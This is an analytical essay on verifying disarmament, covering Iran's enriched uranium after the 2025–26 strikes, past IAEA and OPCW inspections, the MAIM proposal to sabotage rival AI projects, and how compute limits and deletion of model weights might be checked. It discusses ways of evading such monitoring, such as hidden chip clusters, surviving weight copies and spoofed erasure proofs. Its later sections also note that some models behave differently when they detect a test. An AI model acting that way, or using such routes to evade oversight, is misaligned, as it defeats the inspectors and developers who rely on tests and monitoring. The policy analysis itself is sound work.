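The $300 billion works out to about $680 million per kilogram of 60% uranium, compared with about $45,000 per kilogram for Kazakhstan. The Iranian figure was part of the price of ending a war and lifting decades of sanctions, and nobody had yet said who would pay it. Still, it shows how expensive a holder's agreement can become after an attack.

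Even after down-blending on site, a country with working centrifuges could enrich the uranium again fairly quickly, because uranium diluted to 4.5% for reactor fuel has still lost about 845 of the 993 unwanted atoms in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium. That helps explain the disagreement that *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) describes, in which Trump apparently wanted the diluted uranium shipped abroad and Iran wanted to keep it.

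American critics disliked the memorandum for different reasons. In *Reversal of Fortunes* (2026), from the hawkish think tank JINSA, Makovsky, Hannah and colleagues argued that it turned military successes into a strategic defeat. In *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (2026), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, warned that the two sides had hidden their disagreements in vague wording. Acton was proved right within about two weeks, when the ceasefire broke down after the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and struck back. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum "over" (The News International, *Trump says Memorandum of Understanding with Iran ‘is over’*, 2026).

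The blockade resumed on 14 July, and the 60 days ran out on 17 August. The two governments had met twice to discuss carrying out the memorandum, but the promised peace talks never opened, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026). By then American forces had turned back 55 commercial ships, disabled three and boarded two.

Trump says the blockade has cut Iran's seaborne oil exports from two million barrels a day to zero, according to the Egyptian site Elbalad News. At $70 a barrel, that would cost Iran about $140 million a day. Losing that much would give Iran a strong reason to settle, but also to ask a lot in return for its uranium and its hold on the strait, since it has little else left to trade.

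### Where the uranium stands

In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 (AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). China and Russia voted against the referral, and both can veto any action by the council.

In its report of 13 November, the IAEA could not verify the stock. It still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, and it urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return (The Times of Israel, *UN nuclear watchdog increasingly concerned about Iran enrichment plant, report says*). Five days later, Grossi said the agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, had just ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended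 permanently and Iran's conditions were met. He said the inspectors probably wanted to measure how well American weapons had worked (Asharq Al-Awsat).

The table compares three dates. The limits in the first row come from the 2015 deal.

| Date | Enriched uranium | Enrichment plants | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | At most 300 kg, up to 3.67% | One at work, with 5,060 centrifuges | Unusually broad |
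| 12 June 2025 | About 9,875 kg, including 441 kg at 60% | Three at work, plus a new one just declared | Declared sites, but not centrifuge workshops |
| November 2026 | Unknown | Three damaged or destroyed, one never visited | The Bushehr power station |

Iran is much further from a bomb than it was in June 2025, judging by the state of its plants. But the agreement had removed nearly all of the uranium, and inspectors could confirm the removal. After two bombing campaigns, nobody outside Iran can show that any of the 60% stock is gone. Washington has offered $20 million for information about the programme, which inspectors used to collect routinely.

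Satellite images from 24 November show a large underground site under construction between Isfahan and Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security, which analysed the images, could not rule out a nuclear purpose but thought the site might be a missile base (Fakti's *Iran Builds New Huge Underground Facility Between Isfahan and Natanz*). The Pickaxe Mountain site, near Natanz, is up to 100 metres deep and closed to the IAEA, and Trump has said any new attack would hit it (Interfax).

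In early December Trump said he was no longer looking for an agreement, while Iran refused to discuss nuclear matters until the war and blockade ended (India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran*). On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said there was an internal debate about changing the country's nuclear doctrine. He announced no change of policy, but said the religious ruling against nuclear weapons "belonged to the late supreme leader" (Garowe Online's *Iran claims five tankers hit in Hormuz*), whom the attackers had killed.

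### Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Two earlier Israeli raids show why people disagree about what bombing achieves. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started up. Iraq lost its most likely source of plutonium and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began almost ten years later. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during that war, thanked the Israeli air force commander for making his job easier.

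Using Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found instead in 2011 that Iraq's programme had been drifting before Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, without a firm decision or budget for a bomb. Afterwards Saddam Hussein committed far more money and people to a secret effort to enrich uranium. Neither Israel nor the IAEA grasped the effort's size until after the 1991 war. On this view, the raid replaced a reactor that French technicians and inspectors could watch with a programme hidden from outsiders.

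The disagreement is largely about whether Saddam would have sought a bomb without the raid. The raid delayed him if he had already decided to build one, but it may have prompted that decision if he had not. Hal Brands and David Palkki, working from captured Iraqi recordings, found that he was already talking in the late 1970s about how a bomb could help him fight Israel.

A strike can delay a bomb while making a government more likely to decide to build one. Suppose, for illustration, that a government has a 20% chance of deciding to build a bomb and would then need one year. A strike lengthens that to three years but raises the chance of the decision to 50%. Two years after the strike, the chance of a bomb is zero instead of 20%, so the strike looks like a success. After five years, the chance is 50% instead of 20%. In late 2026, it is still too early to tell whether the June 2025 strikes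 will have this effect.

Syria is better evidence than Iraq that bombing can work. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in the eastern desert that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been a reactor. American officials said North Korea had helped build it. Syria cleared the ruins, allowed inspectors one visit and refused more, but there is no public evidence that it tried to build another reactor. It depended on foreign help, had few specialists and fell into civil war in 2011. Iran has thousands of specialists and makes its own centrifuges, so it resembles Iraq much more than Syria. In 2024 the Arms Control Association's *Constraining Iran's Nuclear Potential in the Absence of the JCPOA* predicted that strikes would set Iran back only temporarily and might push it towards a weapon.

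### Killing the people who know

Bombing a plant does not remove the skills behind it, so some governments have attacked the people who have those skills. Gunmen and bombers killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between January 2010 and January 2012. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier weapons research. Iran blamed Israel for all five deaths. In June 2025 Israel openly attacked Iranian scientists, and an Israeli ambassador told the Associated Press that at least 14 had died.

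The effect of these killings is hard to measure. Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout the first series, but enrichment is an industrial process with many trained staff, while weapon design depends on fewer people. If Iran has only a few dozen experienced designers, losing 14 of them would matter far more than losing 14 of several thousand nuclear workers. The public record does not show how many of the dead were designers, or how many students they had trained.

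Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20% and restricted inspections. Iranian hardliners had already wanted such a law, but the killing helped them get it. His death also ended any chance of the interview that the IAEA had sought for years. Killing a scientist stops him from working on a bomb, but it also stops inspectors from learning from him what he built and where he left the records.

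### Legal and moral objections

The UN Charter bans the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Most international lawyers accept that a state may strike first to stop an imminent attack, but not to stop a danger that might appear years later. The council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. IAEA member states have declared in resolutions that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the Charter. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* describes the 2025 and 2026 attacks on Iran as illegal.

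Defenders of such strikes reply that the usual test of imminence suits armies massing on a border, but a government can finish a bomb in secret, after which it may be too late to act. The United States told the Security Council in June 2025 that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. The defenders' argument is strongest when a government has decided to build a weapon and has nearly finished it, and much weaker two days after that government has offered to limit its programme, whatever the offer was worth.

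The laws of war protect scientists from attack as civilians unless they take a direct part in fighting, and most lawyers do not think research counts. Some argue that assembling a weapon for imminent use does count, but this would not cover a physicist driving to work in peacetime. Killing scientists also harms families and passers-by.

The moral case against the wider war rests on its scale, since the war has killed thousands of people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*. The strikes also led Iran to threaten to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments may conclude that declaring a plant to inspectors makes it a target. Gharibabadi's accusation against the IAEA is self-serving, but a country that expects more bombing has a reason to hide the damage.

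### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that governments use a similar threat to restrain AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time, and soon afterwards joined Meta to lead its work on superintelligence.

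The paper's argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A state that built it could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt. Each state should expect sabotage if it makes a reckless bid for dominance, which should deter it from trying. The paper says the leading powers are already in this situation, even without a treaty.

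A holder could not easily protect itself by fortifying its data centre. The paper estimates that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also interfere during construction.

To keep the threat from causing a war, the paper recommends that governments make clear which acts would provoke which responses, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres. It compares an understanding not to fortify data centres with the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The paper says covert interference would come long before any physical attack, which would probably be unnecessary.

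MAIM is meant for rival powers that can make this kind of calculation. For terrorists and small hostile states, the paper instead recommends tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

#### Can a rival see the project?

A deterrent needs a line that both sides can recognise. The paper's main concern is what it calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2025 that this line comes too late and is too hard to see, and suggested drawing it earlier in development. A company that gradually hands over its research to AI may not know when it crossed the line. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are computing.

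Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied to the critics that year that deterrence can work without perfect information, because governments spy on each other's AI companies and can act on a strong suspicion. That is true, but a government that acts on suspicion will sometimes be wrong. After decades of intense spying on Iran, neither American nor Israeli intelligence has publicly accounted for 441 kilograms of the country's uranium.

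#### Will the damage last?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubted in 2025 that the threat of sabotage could deter the way the threat of nuclear retaliation does. A nuclear war would destroy a country, whereas sabotage might only delay a project. If an attack destroyed half of a developer's chips midway through a 90-day training run, and the developer had a saved copy of its progress elsewhere, finishing the run would take another 90 days instead of 45. The attacker would gain a month and a half, and the developer would still have its staff, methods and older models.

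The precedent the paper cites, Stuxnet, supports the same conclusion. This computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. Specialists still disagree about how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program, and few put the delay at more than a year or two.

The defence of MAIM is that a saboteur can strike again, and a state that expects repeated disruption may prefer to negotiate. Delay could also be worth more in AI than in the nuclear field, if a few months are enough for a rival to catch up or for researchers to improve safeguards. But the threat has to work before the developer finishes a dangerous model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

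#### Will it escalate?

In 2025, three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack first, in peacetime, over research that the other side may consider lawful and vital. A government that believes its rival is about to strike may hide its project, speed it up or strike first.

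Iran could not stop the bombers, and it had no nuclear weapons to threaten the United States with. China and the United States both have them, so an attack by either on the other's data centres would carry a risk of nuclear retaliation that neither of Iran's attackers faced. Many data centres also run services for hospitals and banks, so an attack could do harm well beyond the AI project.

Hendrycks and Khoja answered that covert disruption need not lead to war and that the alternatives are worse. A state that believes its rival is about to gain permanent superiority may attack whether or not a doctrine for doing so exists, and rules agreed in advance could make that crisis less dangerous. They also saw the threat of disruption as support for a treaty rather than a substitute for one, since a government is more likely to accept inspection if it would lose the project by cheating.

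That last argument seems the most promising, but it works only until the threat is carried out. A government lets inspectors in because it expects to be safer with them there, and Iran stopped expecting that when it was attacked in June 2025.

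## Checking that nothing was kept back

When a holder gives something up, inspectors check the holder's list for correctness, meaning everything on it exists and matches its description, and for completeness, meaning nothing is missing. They can establish correctness by weighing and sampling what is listed. Completeness is much harder to establish, because inspectors have to look for things nobody has told them about, and no search covers every building in a country.

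Continuity of knowledge saves some of this work. Inspectors measure a drum of uranium once, close it with a numbered seal and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact on the next visit and the recording has no gaps, they can assume the contents are the same. Once the record is broken, they have to measure everything again, and they can't learn from the new measurements where any missing material went. The IAEA is in that position with Iran's enriched uranium.

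### South Africa: reconstructing past production

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October it gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, including a large stock of highly enriched uranium that it had never declared. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, explains in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that South Africa did not have to say what the uranium was for. Kelley inspected sites in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, so he is partly judging his own work. Former IAEA staff told PNNL, an American national laboratory, that other governments wanted assurance that South Africa's declaration was complete.

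The IAEA checked the list by working out how much enriched uranium the country could have made. An enrichment plant cannot create U-235, so all the U-235 that goes in must end up in the enriched product, in the depleted uranium left over, or in losses. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tons of natural uranium, which contains 711 kilograms of U-235. If nearly all of the uranium comes out as depleted uranium with 0.40% U-235, the depleted uranium contains about 399 kilograms of U-235, and the enriched product should contain the other 312.

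Small measurement errors greatly affect this calculation. If the depleted uranium contained 0.43% U-235, the product would hold only about 282 kilograms of U-235, and if it contained 0.37%, about 342. An error of 0.03 percentage points could therefore hide 30 kilograms, more than the 25 that the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), managers at the South African plant that made the HEU had thought depleted uranium was worth little and had never set up formal checks on how they measured it. This is probably why South Africa's figures did not add up at first, so the team looked for other evidence. South Africa initially offered only the plant's operating records, but the team also obtained the plant's accounts and its electricity data since 1980. An enrichment plant uses a lot of power, so a secret production run would be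 hard to hide in the electricity data. The rules required countries to keep such records for only five years, but many of these went back to the mid-1970s.

In September 1992 the team reported that it had found no evidence that the declared stock was incomplete. It had also visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari desert, after receiving information about the site. The team saw a metal shed with a large concrete ramp on the floor, took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. No test had taken place there, but the site had two shafts that South Africa had dug in the 1970s for underground tests.

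On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear bombs and dismantled them. Officials had finished destroying most of the programme's classified documents the day before.

The IAEA team now had to check the history of six bombs that no longer existed. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes four main checks:

- The team went through thousands of records of the plant's operation and shutdowns. Technical reports on the plant's unusual chemistry explained some of its losses, and the gap in the U-235 accounts shrank to what the team considered normal uncertainty.
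- It calculated how much HEU the plant could have produced, and the result was consistent with the declared amount.
- It compared the records of the atomic energy corporation, which made the uranium, with those of Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the bombs. They showed that all the HEU had come back.
- It interviewed senior staff, and compared the logbooks of each bomb's construction with handwritten lists of dismantled parts and the numbers on surviving parts.

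Nobody had kept records of how workers took apart the first bomb, or of the natural and depleted uranium in experimental devices. But the evidence for the HEU came from several kinds of records, kept for different purposes over 15 years, which would have been very difficult to forge consistently. South Africa had also volunteered the information. Even so, it took the IAEA until 2010 to conclude formally that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

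The team itself recommended destroying the remaining photographs and drawings that could help someone build a bomb, and destroying the archives after a further three months. This protected the designs but meant nobody could repeat the check. Kelley's first lesson for future inspections is to analyse evidence thoroughly before destroying it. In the late 1990s, the IAEA then lost its own daily files from South Africa, and somebody shredded the few that turned up in 2008.

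### Libya: what it handed over and what it kept

In December 2003 Libya offered to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. On the nuclear side it surrendered its centrifuge parts, specialised machine tools, a cylinder of uranium gas and a set of bomb drawings. Western intelligence had followed Libya's dealings with the Khan network but did not know about the drawings until Libya handed them over. Kelley takes this disclosure as a sign of good faith.

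The weapons inspection team was Kelley and a French colleague, who spent about 30 working days in the field between them, visited about 20 facilities and had one day to study the drawings. They chose the sites jointly with Libya, which supplied the drivers, so they could not arrive unannounced. Everything Libya declared was within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli, and the two men had no outside information to guide a wider search. Libya also withheld financial and political documents, apparently to conceal corruption. It stopped cooperating soon after the West lifted sanctions.

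No hidden nuclear weapons work has come to light since, but the chemical declaration proved incomplete. In 2004 Libya declared about 25 tons of mustard gas. After Gaddafi's fall in 2011, the new government declared several hundred munitions filled with mustard gas that he had kept back.

Libya also shows why declared material needs continued monitoring. In March 2023 IAEA inspectors found that about 2.5 tons of natural uranium had disappeared from a site outside the government's control. They could notice the loss only because they knew how much should have been there. They located most of it within weeks.

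Inspectors had no such baseline for the bomb drawings. Removing Libya's set could not rule out other copies, because the Khan network also had digital designs.

### Syria: 1,300 tons and the rest

Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons in 2013, after an attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. It declared about 1,300 tons of chemicals. Ships took them abroad in 2014 to be destroyed, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later confirmed that all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed.

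The inspectors doubted Syria's list almost from the start. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), they have raised 26 problems with it since 2014, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions, and had resolved only seven by May 2026. Syria kept enough for its air force to attack with sarin in March 2017, three years after the declared stock had left the country. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*.

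The fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 gave inspectors access they had never had. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in its chemical weapons program. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and interviewed former weapons experts. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. In the same month a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)).

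Something that has been found can still go missing. Syria reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, but they later disappeared. The army opened an investigation, and in May the OPCW was still waiting for the results. Threats also forced inspectors to leave the country in March, and they could not return until the spring.

In June the new government corrected the old declaration, adding a production facility, two storage sites and munitions. It has handed over more than 100,000 documents, though the foreign minister says that Assad's officials hid or destroyed others (Arab News, *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). OPCW inspectors confirmed in August that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, its first verified destruction of chemical weapons since 2014. In early November they found what they believe is equipment for making or using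 such weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). On 26 November the state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

| Country | What inspectors confirmed at first | What came out later | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | The stock of HEU, in 1992 | Six dismantled bombs | The president's announcement in 1993 |
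| Libya | Nuclear equipment and about 25 tons of mustard gas, from 2004 | Several hundred filled munitions | A new government's declaration in 2011 |
| Syria | Destruction of about 1,300 tons of chemicals, from 2014 | Dozens of munitions, a production facility and two storage sites | Access under a new government, from 2025 |

In each country the biggest disclosure followed a political change. Inspectors had known for years that Syria's list was wrong, but they could not locate the unlisted items until Assad fell.

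### Iraq: when missing proof counted as guilt

Inspectors had good reason to distrust Iraq. Its first nuclear declaration after the 1991 Gulf War was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew about. Within weeks inspectors found secret plants and tons of undeclared material. They feared that the inspections would soon end, so they hurried to destroy much of the equipment and lost the chance to study it. When they later asked Iraq for details about equipment they had destroyed, it often answered that they should already know, since they had destroyed it themselves.

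Iraq had also destroyed many chemical and biological weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and without keeping full records, so its accounts could never balance. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that an Iraqi air force document indicated Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had claimed. Blix said these bombs were unaccounted for, but warned a few weeks later against concluding that they existed.

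The American and British governments treated such gaps as evidence of hidden weapons. By then Iraq was cooperating, and the IAEA found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Kelley writes that much of the intelligence inspectors received in 2002 was ten years old and that they had already dealt with it. Informants claimed, for instance, that Iraq had buried HEU in graveyards, although the country had never learned to make it.

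After the invasion in March 2003, a large American search team found no nuclear programme and no secret stockpile of chemical weapons. But Iraq's declarations had been incomplete. The New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 old chemical munitions over the following years, many of them corroded. When Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014, Iraq reported some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds there. These were leftovers rather than the active programmes the invaders had described.

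A small calculation shows where the reasoning went wrong. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a country is hiding weapons, then learns that its records are missing. If 90% of countries that hide weapons would lack records, but so would 80% of chaotic countries that had destroyed their weapons, the chance rises only to 53%. If a search that would have found hidden weapons 70% of the time then finds nothing, the chance falls to 25%. Missing records are weak evidence when an innocent country would probably lack them too, and a good search that finds nothing should outweigh them.

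### The chance that one copy survives

Uranium inspectors can tolerate small losses. If they recover 99% of 600 kilograms, the missing 6 kilograms are too little for a bomb by the IAEA's rule of thumb. But recovering 99 of 100 copies of a model's weights is not enough, because whoever has the last copy has the whole model and can make more.

If there are *n* copies and each is recovered independently with probability *q*, the chance of recovering all of them is *q* to the power *n*.

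| Copies | Each recovered with 99% probability | Each recovered with 99.9% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

To be 95% sure of getting all of 100 copies, inspectors would need to recover each one with a probability of about 99.95%.

Assuming that deletions succeed or fail independently can overstate the risk that a copy survives. Suppose all 100 copies are in one company's storage system, and a single command has a 99% chance of deleting them all. If each copy instead had an independent 99% chance of being deleted, the chance that none survived would be only 37%.

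The estimate can also be too optimistic. Suppose inspectors are certain to recover 99 of 100 copies, but an employee has hidden the last one where they will never find it. The average recovery rate is still 99%, yet the chance that no copy survives is zero. This is the more realistic worry when somebody wants to keep the model, because inspectors can infer little about a deliberately hidden copy from the ones they find easily. They may also not know *n*, and any surviving copy can be duplicated, which increases *n* again.

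Continuity of knowledge would help only if it covered every machine that held the weights, from the moment the developer finished training the model. A trillion-parameter model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection, so a 15-minute gap in the records would be long enough for someone to copy the weights.

### Proving that a machine is empty

A holder can prove something narrower, that a particular machine no longer contains a file. In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a method for small devices such as sensors, called a proof of secure erasure. It works like this:

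1. The inspector establishes how much memory the device has and cuts its connections to other machines.
2. The inspector sends it enough fresh random data to fill all of that memory. Random data cannot be compressed, so the device can store it only by overwriting what was there.
3. The inspector asks a question that the device can answer only if it holds the data, such as what certain blocks contain. Another option is to ask for a short fingerprint calculated from all the data with a new key.
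4. The inspector compares the answer with one calculated from a separate copy of the random data.

The inspector has to send the data itself. A device that received only a short recipe for generating the data could store the recipe alongside the old file and compute each answer when asked.

Suppose a server has 30,000 gigabytes of storage and its owner secretly keeps a 1,000-gigabyte model on it. The server has no room for about 3.3% of the random data. Each question about a randomly chosen block has a 3.3% chance of exposing the missing data, so the owner has about a 0.1% chance of passing 200 questions. Sending the data over a 10-gigabit connection would take nearly seven hours per server, which is slow for a large data centre but possible.

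The proof fails if the server has storage the inspector does not know about, or a hidden link to another machine that can answer for it. Even a perfect proof covers only the machine inspected, and the owner could have copied the model to a portable drive beforehand.

The method is still useful where the number of machines is small and known. A cloud company could use it to show that it had wiped a former customer's model from rented servers. The method would not help with models the public has already downloaded.

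### What inspectors could check under an AI agreement

Recent proposals for AI agreements mostly focus on things inspectors can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit training runs by the total number of calculations they use. Runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about four and five times the upper limit, respectively.

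The agreement would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside a monitored site. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the upper limit. But 100 hidden groups of 16 could reach it in 18 days if they worked together without losing efficiency. Scher therefore suggests that governments may also want to prohibit research on spreading training across many sites.

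At a monitored site, inspectors would face a version of South Africa's accounting problem. On the same assumption, a data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of those calculations, the remaining 5% is about 1.6 × 10²⁴, enough for an illegal training run. So they would need to check what the chips were doing as well as add up the totals.

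Barnett and colleagues rated how ready such measures are, and they call the ratings preliminary. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, and "low" means there is no working prototype. The last column combines limits stated in the three papers.

| What to check | Readiness | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | High for tracking shipments and inspecting data centres; low for chips that report their own location | Small secret data centres may escape |
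| Large training runs | High for monitoring whole data centres; low for monitoring through software or special hardware | Better methods get more from the same amount of computing |
| Research staff | High for tracking key people; medium for monitoring their research | Governments could abuse it, and AI may replace the staff |
| Deletion of a model | No rating | Weights that have spread are very hard to control |

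Scher's list of 28 measures deals mainly with research. For secret projects, Scher trusts whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work most. An American financial regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The chemical weapons treaty lets inspectors search any site at short notice. This could be a model for AI, although no country has ever invoked the provision.

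Known laboratories could host permanent inspectors, as American nuclear power stations have since 1978, or let an AI system read their code and report only suspected violations. Inspectors would then have to check that the AI saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Scher also suggests having at least five employees sign a statement that their laboratory is obeying the rules. This would be cheap, but Scher concedes it would not work against a highly competent adversary.

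Another option is to test finished models and investigate any that are unexpectedly capable. Testing cannot expose a project that keeps its model secret, and some models now behave differently when they detect a test.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and expects it to get worse as AI takes over research. A secret project today needs skilled people, who can be followed, interviewed or persuaded to talk. Once AI systems can do the work, such a project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. There would then be no one like the informants who revealed the most about past weapons programmes.

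None of the 28 measures checks that a developer has deleted a model. The closest one would restrict chips to running approved models, so that a hidden copy would be useless on them. Scher notes that chips cannot yet reliably prove which model they are running, and that similar controls on films and music have a poor record. The restriction would also apply only to monitored chips. Anyone could keep 16 H100s outside a monitored site, and together these have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a hidden copy of a trillion-parameter model.
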